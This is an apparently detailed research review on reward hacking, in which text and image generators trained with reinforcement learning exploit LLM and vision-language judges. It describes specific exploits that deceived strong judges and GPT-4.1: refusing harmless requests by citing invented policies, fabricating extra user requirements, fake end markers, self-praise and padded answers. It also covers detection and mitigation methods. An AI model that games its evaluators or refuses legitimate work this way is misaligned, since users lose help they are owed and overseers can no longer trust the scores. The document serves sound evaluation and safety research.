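The gold-standard judge gave this output a 9. In its written reasoning, it treated the invented rule as real, concluded that the refusal was correct, and said that the output contained nothing adversarial. The judge carried out the check its instructions required, but based it on premises supplied by the output. It still missed this pattern after the team changed the format and structure of its prompt and added rules to catch it.

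Exposure offers a possible explanation for the slow start, since the generator would rarely have produced the whole combination by chance early in training.

The trick also worked on a judge not used in training. In the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The benchmark has 250 creative-writing prompts and 500 hard prompts, mostly on software and mathematics. The table shows scores in percent, adjusted for style. One Llama generator was trained with the pointwise judge just described, and the other with a judge that compares pairs of answers. The remaining models are from 2025.

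| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pointwise reasoning judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2 | 48.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.5 | 47.9 |

A small model that had learned to refuse harmless requests ranked above DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 in creative writing, but did much worse on the hard prompts. The two Qwen generators did not do as well as this model on Arena-Hard, which the team attributes to differences between the starting models.

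The generator trained with the pairwise judge used another version of the trick. In the published example, it answered a request for a short program and then restated the request with extra requirements the user had never made, such as exact headings and a fixed last word. Its answer met all of them, and the competing answer did not. It then added dozens of false end markers and repeatedly claimed success. As a safeguard, Arena-Hard tells GPT-4.1 to write its own answer before comparing the two. In this case GPT-4.1 copied the generator's program and the invented headings into its own answer, then marked the other model down for ignoring the user's instructions. Without the adjustment for style, this generator scored 99.2% in creative writing and 97.2% on the hard prompts, higher than every other model on the list.

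### What separated the two groups

Liu and colleagues varied one part of the set-up at a time to find out which feature of the reasoning judges mattered.

**Judge size.** With larger non-reasoning judges, the generators' gold-standard scores peaked higher and collapsed later, but they still collapsed. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) found a similar effect in mathematics, also with judges that wrote no reasoning. Late in training, Qwen2.5 judges with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters accepted 99%, 86% and 47% of a small generator's wrong answers. A reasoning judge with 1.7 billion parameters was also too small to keep the generators' gold-standard scores from falling, although they peaked higher and fell less than with a non-reasoning judge of the same size.

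The team trained Llama against the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge with four KL penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. All four runs ended in reward hacking, as did the run without a penalty.

The gold-standard judge wrote a rubric for each prompt, and the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge received these rubrics both during its own training and when scoring the generator. Its agreement rose from 87.8 to 89.7, slightly above the best reasoning judge's, but the generators trained against it still hacked the reward.

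Two judges learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without seeing the gold-standard judge's reasoning. Generators trained against them scored well only with their own judge, as happens with judges that do not reason. Using the original Qwen3-4B in reasoning mode as the judge, without training it to judge, led to only small improvements.

**Length of reasoning.** The team also had the gold-standard judge reason at low and medium effort, and trained 8-billion-parameter judges on its outputs. At low, medium and high effort, the judges wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens, and their agreement was 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3. Generators trained with the low-effort judge hacked the reward more severely than those trained with the medium-effort judge, and neither group matched the generators trained with the high-effort judge. The low-effort judge also had about a quarter fewer training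 examples, so reasoning length was not the only difference.

**Pairwise judges.** A reasoning judge and a non-reasoning judge, each with 8 billion parameters, learned to choose the better of two answers. The reasoning judge agreed with the gold-standard judge in 94.8% of cases, and the non-reasoning judge in 90.0%. An answer's reward was its win rate within its group, which made training about six times slower. As with pointwise scores, only the Llama generator trained with the reasoning judge did well with the gold-standard judge.

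The next table sets the pointwise judges' agreement beside the outcome of training.

| Judge | Learned from the teacher's reasoning? | Agreement | Generators' scores with the gold-standard judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | No | 87.8 | Collapse |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | No | 89.7 | Collapse |
| 4B, reinforcement learning only | No | 85.1 | Stay low or collapse |
| 8B, reinforcement learning only | No | 86.0 | Stay low or collapse |
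| 8B, low effort | Yes | 79.9 | Clear reward hacking |
| 8B, medium effort | Yes | 86.0 | Better, but uneven |
| 4B, high effort | Yes | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, high effort | Yes | 89.3 | High |

A judge's agreement on a fixed test set did not predict the outcome of training against it. Three of these judges have an agreement of about 86, but one led to reward hacking, one to mixed results and one to high scores. Training against the judge with the highest agreement failed.

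The last column needs care, however, because it records the gold-standard judge's scores. At the top of the ranking, at least for Llama, a high score meant that the generator had learned to deceive that judge. The controls show what makes a trained generator score well with gpt-oss-120b, but not what makes it write better answers. For users, a model that refuses nearly everything may be worse than one whose scores collapsed.

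### Did the judges inherit their teacher's blind spots?

Liu and colleagues conclude that training a judge on the reasoning behind the scores, not only the scores, can be critical. Their results also fit a less favourable reading, in which distillation may have copied the teacher's errors along with its skill, so that the teacher overrated the same responses as the student. This is an inference that the study did not test directly.

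The best evidence for this is the control without distillation. Those judges also reasoned at length and agreed with the teacher almost as often, but the exploits that generators found against them did not work on the teacher. The published example suggests a mechanism. In its reasoning, the teacher checks whether a policy allows the request. A student that learned to reason the same way would also check, so an invented policy could mislead both. A judge that learned only the scores has no such step to exploit, so its generator would find other flaws, which the teacher may not share.

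Alternatively, good reasoning may have closed off the crude exploits, leaving only those that work on capable judges in general. Consistent with this, the trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not the teacher. However, GPT-4.1 and the teacher both come from OpenAI, so this is not fully independent evidence. The experiment used only one teacher, so it cannot separate this explanation from inheritance. Repeating it with a teacher from another developer would help, because if the exploits changed with the teacher, inheritance would be the better explanation.

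Research on other kinds of judges makes it plausible that a reasoning judge inherits its teacher's biases. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that small judges trained on a larger model's data favour that model's answers regardless of their quality. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) reviews findings that student models keep recognizable traces of their teachers, and warns that agreement between related models may not be independent confirmation.

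In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) studied how a judge's errors affect the generator trained with it. They trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say that they didn't know. In the training set, one strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers about capitals of former states. On questions it had never trained on, the Llama generator trained with this judge declined to name 98% of the former capitals that it had known. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of them.

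Using a majority vote of five judges instead of one removed 85% and 95% of these answers in the two generators, because the judges shared the same doubt. These judges gave probabilities without written reasoning, and the tasks had known answers, so the result supports the inference about distillation only indirectly. But it does show that a judge's error about a whole category can spread far beyond the training examples, and that other judges may not detect it.

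### A bias planted on purpose

If even a strong judge can be deceived, an experiment needs another way to detect when hacking begins. Wang, Hao and colleagues planted a flaw themselves, a bonus from a second judge, so they knew what to look for. They measured quality by the rubric judge's score without the bonus. Both judges were Qwen3.5 models with 27 billion parameters. The team checked the rubric judge's scores by hand at 24 points in training, and these differed from human scores by 0.095 on average on a scale from 0 to 1.

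The team defined hacking as beginning when the average bonus had passed a threshold and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers. Because any single threshold is arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the step that came up most often.

The table lists the six settings in which the generator, Qwen3-4B, exploited the bonus. The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. A value of 1 means it was equally common in both, and a lower value means it was rarer in good answers. The last column covers an automatic detector described below.

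| Feature | Task | Odds ratio | Start of hacking (range) | Detector's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing | Medical questions | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) | 75 |
| Certain words | Medical questions | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
| Certain words | Instruction following | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) | 132 |
| Format | Instruction following | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
| Self-praise | Medical questions | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) | 454 |
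| Self-praise | Instruction following | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) | 482 |

Self-praise had the lowest odds ratios and clearly took the longest to appear on both tasks, although there were only six cases. A short training run could therefore end before a generator learns to praise itself, and a developer might wrongly conclude that the judge does not reward self-praise.

Once hacking had begun, the share of answers with the feature usually rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The exception was the format, a strict three-part answer structure. When simply asked to produce each feature, Qwen3-4B succeeded only 66% of the time with the format, compared with 95 to 100% for the others. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 made hacking start at step 70 instead of step 133 for certain words in medical answers, but it did not make the format spread faster. At every bonus size, the format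 took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers.

Hacking also made the generators less capable. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the generator trained without a bonus scored 33.3, while those trained with one scored between 23.7 and 27.3. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, the generator trained without a bonus scored 47.4, while the one that had learned self-praise scored 36.1, down from 42.8 before training. On Arena-Hard, however, the generator that had learned self-praise while training on instructions scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the one trained without a bonus. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that some of the exploits also appeal to the benchmark's judge, which would be a milder case of what happened with Llama.

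### Finding the step at which hacking begins

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows which flaw to look for, and the judge's score keeps rising. Wang, Hao and colleagues therefore built an agent that searches training logs for the point where reward hacking starts. They gave it the prompts, the rubrics, the generator's answers and the total reward at each step, but not the bonus or the quality score.

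The agent first compares answers from the beginning, middle and end of training. It forms a hypothesis about what has changed, writes short programs to count how often the suspected feature occurs, and narrows the search to the steps where the count rises. With Qwen3.5-plus, its estimates were 20 steps off on average, and four of the six fell within the range in the table. Claude Code, a general coding agent, was 33 steps off with the same model and 46 with Claude Opus. A simpler monitor, which read three answers at each of 16 fixed steps without comparing them, raised no alarm in three of the six runs, and showing it the total reward did not help.

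The agent cost about five cents per run, so a developer could afford to use it routinely. It was better at identifying when the change happened than what caused it. For example, it described the blessings as padding with commentary. All six logs contained hacking, and each had a single planted feature, so the test did not measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm or how it would handle several flaws at once. The features also left visible traces in the wording or layout. An exploit made of plausible but false content would be harder to find by counting.

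### Rubric judges checked by a panel

Real judges have many flaws at once, none of them introduced deliberately. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how far generators exploit such judges by comparing each training judge with a panel of three stronger models from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6).

Their judges grade an answer against a list of criteria written for the prompt. For each criterion, the judge writes an explanation and then decides whether the answer meets it. In their data every criterion had a positive weight, so the reward is

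reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

If the criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2 and an answer meets only the first and last, the reward is 0.7. The score is graded even though each decision is yes or no.

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 science prompts. In each field, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the other used a strong judge, gpt-oss-120b, which Liu and colleagues had used as their gold standard. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% in both fields.

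The main measure, the exploitation rate, covers only what the generator has just learned. Every 25 steps, the researchers collect the criteria that the training judge now counts as met but did not 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members reject. It is a cautious estimate, because a criterion doesn't count as exploited if even one panel member accepts it as met.

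| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rises from 39% to 65% | Rises from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, nearly two thirds of the generator's newly gained credit was for criteria that the panel unanimously judged unmet. The rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points for larger generators, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

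The generator trained with the weak judge improved at first. The panel's reward for its medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 while the training judge's reward kept rising. Its HealthBench score, graded by GPT-4.1, also rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The generator trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 on HealthBench at step 350 and stayed close to that level.

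Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something that the answer implied or left out. In 29%, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the precise claim required. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The generators had learned to write answers that the judges marked generously, without relying on a single trick like Llama's invented rules.

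Running three large models over every checkpoint is expensive, so the team also looked for a warning sign that needs no judge. They showed the generator the rubric, had it write ten answers per prompt, and measured how probable those answers would be if it had not seen the rubric:

gap = average of [log p(answer | prompt) − log p(answer | prompt, rubric)], per token

The gap is usually negative, and it approaches zero as the generator's answers without the rubric become more like those it would write with the rubric in view. In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's reward closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of that reward's peak. The training judge's reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it gave no reason to stop earlier. The method depends on the generator being good at following a rubric when it sees one. The generator in these runs could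 do this even before training, when its medical answers scored 0.75 with the rubric in view and 0.25 without it.

### When the judge applies a flawed rubric correctly

The strong judge made few mistakes, but the generator trained with it still got worse in ways that the rubric did not cover. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical generator's answers from before and after this training. The panel preferred the later answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the earlier ones on 78.4% when it judged without it.

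The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the losses were.

| Aspect | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics explain much of this pattern. About 90% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Less than 9% depended on the absence of errors or other faults. It is far easier to list what a good answer should mention than all the ways it could go wrong. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Longer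 answers contained more claims, and more of them were false.

This evidence is correlational because the team did not train a generator with rebalanced rubrics. Training with the strong judge instead of the weak one cut the loss in overall quality by more than half in both fields. But even in the best case, the science run with the strong judge, the trained generator won only 37.6% of comparisons made without a rubric.

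The apparent size of the loss also depends on how the panel judges. The panel's instructions for judging without a rubric were to count false claims and to rate a short, accurate answer above a long one with several mistakes, which puts a generator that has learned to be thorough at a disadvantage. On prompts from HealthBench, the same generator's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the team's own medical prompts. Medical and science experts had checked the panel's decisions on individual criteria for answers from older models, and the panel members agreed with the experts about as well as gpt-oss-120b did. No people compared the answers from before and after training, so the finding that the generator got worse also depends on language models' judgments.

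## Reward hacking when the judge scores images and video

An image generator can learn to make pictures that its judge overrates, though the invented rules and self-praise that fooled judges of text are of little use for images. As the reward keeps rising, people can often see the pictures get worse, with garish colours, the same style whatever the prompt requested, and extra limbs on bodies.

### Different rewards, different failures

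Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the image generator Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps with each of three rewards, none of which writes out its reasoning. HPS is a scalar reward model trained on people's preferences between images. Grounding DINO is an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are in the image. ORM is a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input) fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt.

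With HPS as the reward, the images became oversaturated and followed their prompts less well. The quality metrics began to collapse soon after step 1,200. With the detector or ORM, the generator drew simple scenes centred on the requested objects, and scores for beauty and technical quality fell. Combining HPS with the detector made training steadier but did not remove the unnatural colours. Every set-up produced structural artifacts, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

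The table shows GPT-4o's ratings of the 7-billion-parameter version on the WISE benchmark (higher is better). ArtifactReward is an extra reward that Hong and colleagues designed to penalize artifacts.

| Reward in training | Match with prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
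| Grounding DINO | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| Grounding DINO and ArtifactReward | 0.447 | 0.630 | 0.547 |
| ORM | 0.442 | 0.580 | 0.598 |
| ORM and ArtifactReward | 0.467 | 0.636 | 0.584 |

HPS shows the clearest hacking. It improved aesthetics but reduced realism and slightly worsened the match, while ORM improved all three scores. The 1-billion-parameter version started from much lower scores, and every reward improved all three. A generator can therefore get better overall and still pick up artifacts.

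To find out why images with artifacts still earned high rewards, the team collected 202 pairs, each with one clean and one flawed image for the same prompt. The next table counts the pairs in which each model scored the clean image higher. For accuracy, a tie counts as half right.

| Reward model | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42 |
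| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80 |

HPS did little better than chance, and ORM and the detector gave both images the same score in more than 70% of pairs. With such rewards, an artifact barely lowers the generator's score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem as compression. When a reward gives good and bad outputs the same score, the generator can produce whichever is easier without losing reward.

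*DRM* (2026) blames the judges' eyesight. Vision-language judges typically use an image encoder that preserves what a picture is about but loses structural detail. If the encoder drops a sixth finger, the judge can write a careful justification for a high anatomy score. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because ArtifactReward is itself an ordinary vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with a better question. Its score is

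reward = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

where the probabilities are for its answer to whether the image contains artifacts. A program repeatedly rewrote the question, using about 200 labelled images to test each version. One resulting prompt names irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and excludes deliberate artistic effects. The judge writes no reasoning, so at least some of the missing information was available to a judge that knew what to look for.

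Adding ArtifactReward raised GPT-4o's realism ratings for both sizes of Janus-Pro with every reward tested, but usually lowered its aesthetics ratings. ArtifactReward still scored the flawed image higher in 39 of the 202 pairs, so a generator could exploit some artifacts.

### Uniform styles and missed instructions

UniGenBench++ includes a category for whether an image has the requested style. The table shows two projects' results for scalar rewards. The first three rows come from Wang, Wei and colleagues, who used MultiReward as a baseline for RationalRewards. The last two come from *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026), which used HPSv3, a later member of the HPS family.

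| Generator | Reward | Style before | Style after |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | MultiReward | 85.0 | 76.1 |
| SD-3.5-Medium | MultiReward | 89.8 | 77.6 |
| Qwen-Image | MultiReward | 94.7 | 83.8 |
| SD-3.5-Medium, short prompts | HPSv3 | 87.6 | 81.2 |
| SD-3.5-Medium, long prompts | HPSv3 | 91.7 | 82.7 |

Style fell by 6 to 12 points in every case, even though SD-3.5-Medium's overall score rose with MultiReward. In one of Kao and colleagues' examples, the prompt described only a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. After 500 steps of training with HPSv3, the generator added a person, and HPSv3 still gave the image a high score. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) also reports that HPSv3 favours attractive images that don't follow the prompt, so the paper mainly uses comparisons by Gemini 3 Flash as its reward.

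Rewarding a generator for following the prompt also creates problems. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a generator trained with a preference reward and further rewards for following the prompt. GPT-5.4, an independent judge, gave this recipe win rates of 56% and 61% with two different preference rewards. But the researchers audited 205 failures of their best generator at that stage and found two recurring hacks. The generator added garbled text to objects such as napkins when the prompt asked for no text, and it replaced requested illustration styles with cinematic photorealism. The reward for faithfulness could also encourage it to clutter the picture with extra objects that made the requested concepts easier to recognize.

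### RewardDance: larger judges and the word "yes"

The strongest claim that a generative judge resists such hacking comes from ByteDance. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RewardDance*, say that their large judges resolve the problem. The judge receives a prompt, two images and a list of criteria, and answers whether the second image is better than the first. The reward is

r = P("yes" | image 1, image 2, prompt, criteria)

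Image 1 is a reference, chosen before reinforcement learning begins. The generator makes up to 16 images for a prompt, and the judge compares them in pairs to find the best. During training, each new image has to beat a reference chosen this way, and the gradient of the reward flows back into the generator. The generator Seedream 3.0 later scored 83.6 out of 100 when the references were the best two of 16 images, but 80.6 when they were the worst two.

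Wu and colleagues trained judges of five sizes. Human evaluators then checked whether the trained generators' images contained the key elements of their prompts.

| Judge's parameters | Judge's accuracy on unfamiliar pairs (%) | FLUX.1-dev | Seedream 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | – | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1 billion | 69.1 | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2 billion | 69.6 | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 4 billion | 71.9 | 72.2 | 79.5 |
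| 8 billion | 71.9 | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26 billion | 80.9 | 73.6 | 84.8 |

The pattern also held for video. Evaluators preferred videos made after training to those made before it by a margin of 28 percentage points with the smallest judge and 49 with the largest.

These human scores are good evidence that larger judges make better rewards. They are weaker evidence about hacking, because people scored only the finished generators and only on whether the requested content was present. A generator could score higher on this measure while its images became more alike or developed artifacts.

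The generative format itself contributed little. All the judges had 8 billion parameters, and the scalar judge produced most of Seedream's improvement, raising its score from 74.1 to 80.7. The score was 81.0 with a judge that gave the probability of "yes" for a single image, and 81.6 with one that compared the image with a reference. For FLUX.1-dev, the scores with the same three judges were 70.8, 71.6 and 73.0.

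Written reasoning can't directly protect the reward either. The judge learned from a stronger model's explanations, some giving the verdict first and others the reasons first. Wu and colleagues used the verdict-first format to train generators more efficiently. The reward is the probability of the first word, so nothing the judge writes afterwards can affect it. Learning to explain may still have improved the judge, as learning from critiques did for Yang and colleagues' image-editing judge. Adding the explanations to the training of Wu and colleagues' judge raised Seedream's score from 81.6 to 83.6. The comparison showed a gain in quality but did not measure hacking.

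### What variation in the reward can show

Wu and colleagues base their claim about hacking mainly on the variance of the reward, which they measured over a sliding window of 1,000 training steps. The variance shrank early with judges of 1 and 2 billion parameters, but stayed large until late in training with 26 billion parameters. They take low variance to mean that the generator has settled on uniform images that reliably score well, and high variance to mean that it is still exploring.

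Low variation in the reward can have other explanations. Because the reward is a probability, its variance cannot exceed m(1 − m), where m is its average. The standard deviation can be as high as 0.46 at an average of 0.7, but at most 0.14 at an average of 0.98. The reward therefore varies little when a lenient judge gives most images high scores, or when an accurate judge does so because the generator has become better than the references.

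The variance of the scores also doesn't measure how varied the images are. A generator that draws everything in one style may score well on some prompts and badly on others, while a generator with many styles may get 0.95 on all of them. Noise in the judge adds variance too, and the window mixes all of these effects with changes over time.

Other teams interpret the same kind of curve differently:

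| Judge | Its reward variation | The team's interpretation | Interpretation of rival judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardDance, 26 billion parameters | Stays high | Continued exploration, resistance to hacking | Low with small judges, a sign of hacking |
| RationalRewards | Falls during training | Smooth convergence | High with EditReward, unstable; low with MultiReward, unable to tell good images apart |
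| AutoRubric-T2I | Low | A cleaner signal | High with HPSv3, noisy; very low with PickScore, insensitive |

Bai and colleagues count the wider spread of scores within groups as an advantage of their Thinking Reward Model. The two teams' measurements differ, so their results don't necessarily conflict. But each team took its own judge's level of variation as a good sign, whether high or low. Low reward variation can indicate that GRPO has few differences left to learn from, but the amount of variation can't show whether the generator is exploiting the judge.

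### Does having to justify a score help?

RationalRewards does write an assessment during the generator's training. Wang, Wei and colleagues argue that this makes the reward hard to inflate, because the judge has to justify its rating of each aspect, and a good justification needs visible support in the image. In their examples, Qwen-Image's output got visibly worse under scalar rewards while the reward rose, but kept its quality under RationalRewards. On prompts held out from training, the reward from RationalRewards rose along with the benchmark scores for both Qwen-Image and the editor Flux.1 Kontext.

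Those curves are better evidence than a single final score, because hacking would have made them diverge. The style scores also support the claim. With RationalRewards, the style score changed by +2.2 points for FLUX.1-dev, −0.2 for SD-3.5-Medium and +1.9 for Qwen-Image, whereas MultiReward lowered it by at least 9 points for each model. An untrained Qwen3-VL-32B, which can also write critiques, lowered it by 5 points for SD-3.5-Medium and did not lower it for the other two.

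However, RationalRewards and MultiReward differ in many ways besides reasoning, including their base models, their training data and the number of aspects they score. The argument also depends on the judge giving its reasons before its scores, which RationalRewards doesn't do when it assesses a single image. A judge can also give reasons for a wrong score. Wang, Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their judge inherits the blind spots of the model that wrote its training explanations, for example in fine details of physics.

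It is also unclear how far they optimized the generators against the judge. They trained the generators with LoRA, which updates only small add-on matrices and so limits how far a model can change. The paper gives the compute for training one generator as about 384 GPU-hours in one place and about 16 in another. Liu, Yu and colleagues' text generators improved for hundreds of steps before their main exploit took over, so a run without visible hacking may have ended too early for it to appear.

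A fair test of whether reasoning before scoring reduces reward hacking would use two versions of one judge, trained on the same labels, with one scoring before it writes its reasons and the other after. Researchers would train generators against both versions until a generator learned to hack at least one of them. People would rate images from several points during training without knowing where each image came from. Neither RewardDance nor RationalRewards includes such a comparison.

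### Explicit rules without written reasoning

AutoRubric-T2I offers indirect evidence on whether the protection comes from writing or from having separate criteria, because it has criteria but writes nothing.

The method starts with 256 pairs of images and people's preferences between them. Gemini 3 Flash explains each preference and turns the explanations into general rules, such as including every requested object. Qwen3-VL-8B then scores both images of each pair on every rule, using the probability that it answers "yes" when asked whether the image satisfies the rule. A logistic regression finds the weights that best predict people's choices, with a penalty that sets the weights of redundant rules to zero. Gemini proposes new rules for pairs that the current set ranks wrongly, and the cycle repeats for up to ten rounds. The final reward is

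reward = Σ wⱼ · P("yes" | rule j, prompt, image)

with up to 20 rules, and therefore up to 20 questions per image. The table shows SD-3.5-Medium's scores after training, with both rule sets derived from HPSv3's preference data. AutoRule is an earlier method that gives every rule equal weight.

| Reward | TIIF, short prompts | TIIF, long prompts | UniGenBench++, short | UniGenBench++, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
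| None | 65.3 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 64.0 |
| HPSv3 | 68.8 | 64.3 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
| AutoRule | 69.1 | 67.2 | 62.1 | 66.3 |
| AutoRubric-T2I | 71.6 | 67.9 | 62.7 | 66.9 |

Training with HPSv3 as the reward lowered the generator's score on UniGenBench++, while training with either set of rules raised it, so explicit criteria may prevent some hacking even when the judge writes no reasoning. Weighting and refining the rules helped less than introducing them, except on TIIF's short prompts. The experiment did not test a reward in which Qwen3-VL-8B answers a single overall question, so part of the gain could come from the judge model instead of the rules.

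Kao and colleagues also had 30 graduate students choose one of four images for each of 20 prompts. The images came from the original generator and three versions trained with, respectively, a scalar reward, AutoRule and AutoRubric-T2I. The students chose the AutoRubric-T2I image 44.8% of the time, against 25% by chance. The reported 95% interval, 40.7% to 48.9%, is about what 600 independent choices would give, but the real uncertainty is larger because the study used only 20 prompts.

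Rules also let a developer see a judge's flaws and delete the rules that cause them. In the set learned from HPSv3's data, one of the more heavily weighted rules puts composition and atmosphere above literal accuracy, including correct text and object counts, when the image is much more attractive. The rule reflects people's choices in that data, and generators exploit the same preference in HPSv3 itself.

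### Vision-language judges in video training

There are few clear cases of a video generator exploiting a judge that reasons before scoring. *Wan-R1* (2026) comes close. It trained a video generator to solve mazes and prompted Qwen2.5-VL to assess whether each video showed a correct solution. The generator learned to show an agent moving confidently along a plausible but wrong path. A program that compared the path with the correct one gave a more reliable reward, but most videos have no known correct answer to compare against. The paper concludes that learned rewards are especially easy to exploit in video, but a maze experiment can't establish that without a matching text task.

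*Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations* (2026) reports no clear evidence of reward hacking. A language model wrote code for animations, three vision-language models answered 4 to 12 questions about each resulting video, and a majority vote decided the reward. People agreed with the judges on 100% of the original model's videos and on 86.9% of those from the 32-billion-parameter version after reinforcement learning. Some decline is natural, because most of the early videos failed outright and were easy to agree on. But hacking would also lower agreement, so the percentages alone can't rule it out. Comparing how often the judges passed videos that people rejected, before and after training, would be more informative.

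Judges can also understate how much training improves a generator. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) compares single images from a generator trained with reinforcement learning with the best of 16 images from the untrained generator, as chosen by a vision-language model. On prompts about the position of objects, people in two separate checks found the trained generator's images correct more often, by 37 and 39 percentage points. The lead was only 6.3 and 10.1 points when one vision-language model judged the images, and 16.5 points in both checks when a model from a different family did. One possible reason is that picking the best of 16 is also a form of optimization, which favours images that such models wrongly accept.

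## Ways to limit reward hacking, and how well they work

A developer can change how the generator learns from the judge's scores, improve the judge, or monitor training and intervene. Each approach has reduced reward hacking in some experiments, but has failed in others or has gaps its tests did not cover.

### Restricting the generator's update

The KL penalty slows good changes to the generator as well as bad ones. Liu, Yu and colleagues tried it at four strengths, and none stopped reward hacking.

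In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) propose a restriction aimed more directly at exploits. They argue that exploits often sit on sharp peaks of the reward, where a small change to an output greatly lowers its score. Two nearly identical outputs should have nearly the same true quality, so if their scores differ widely, the judge is wrong about at least one of them.

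Suppose that in a share P of the generator's pairs of outputs, the two outputs are nearly identical but their scores differ by more than K. If the true rewards of such pairs differ by at most D, which is smaller than K, the judge's Bradley-Terry loss exceeds that of the true reward by at least

2 · (σ(K) − σ(D))² · P

With K = 2, D = 0.5 and P = 10%, the excess is at least 0.013. A generator that avoids sharp peaks produces fewer such pairs, which removes this part of the judge's error.

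Gradient regularization steers the generator towards flatter regions by penalizing the size of the gradient. Training maximizes

average reward − γ · ‖gradient of the average reward‖²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. One update works as follows.

1. The algorithm computes the gradient from a batch of scored outputs.
2. It shifts the weights slightly along that gradient and computes the gradient again, reusing the same outputs and scores.
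3. The difference between the two gradients indicates how to make the gradient smaller, and the algorithm adds this correction to the ordinary update.

The extra gradient adds little to training time because most of that time is spent generating outputs. In one of the team's set-ups, generation took 7.4 seconds per step, while the update took 0.15 seconds with regularization and 0.06 without.

Ackermann and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K with small Qwen2.5 generators. The reward was a score from 1 to 5 from a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that saw the correct answer, rather than an exact check of the answer. Without regularization, the judge's scores for the 0.5-billion-parameter generator climbed sharply, while the generator's accuracy peaked early and then fell. The generator had learned to add unnecessary brackets and new HTML tags. The table gives accuracy after training, in percent.

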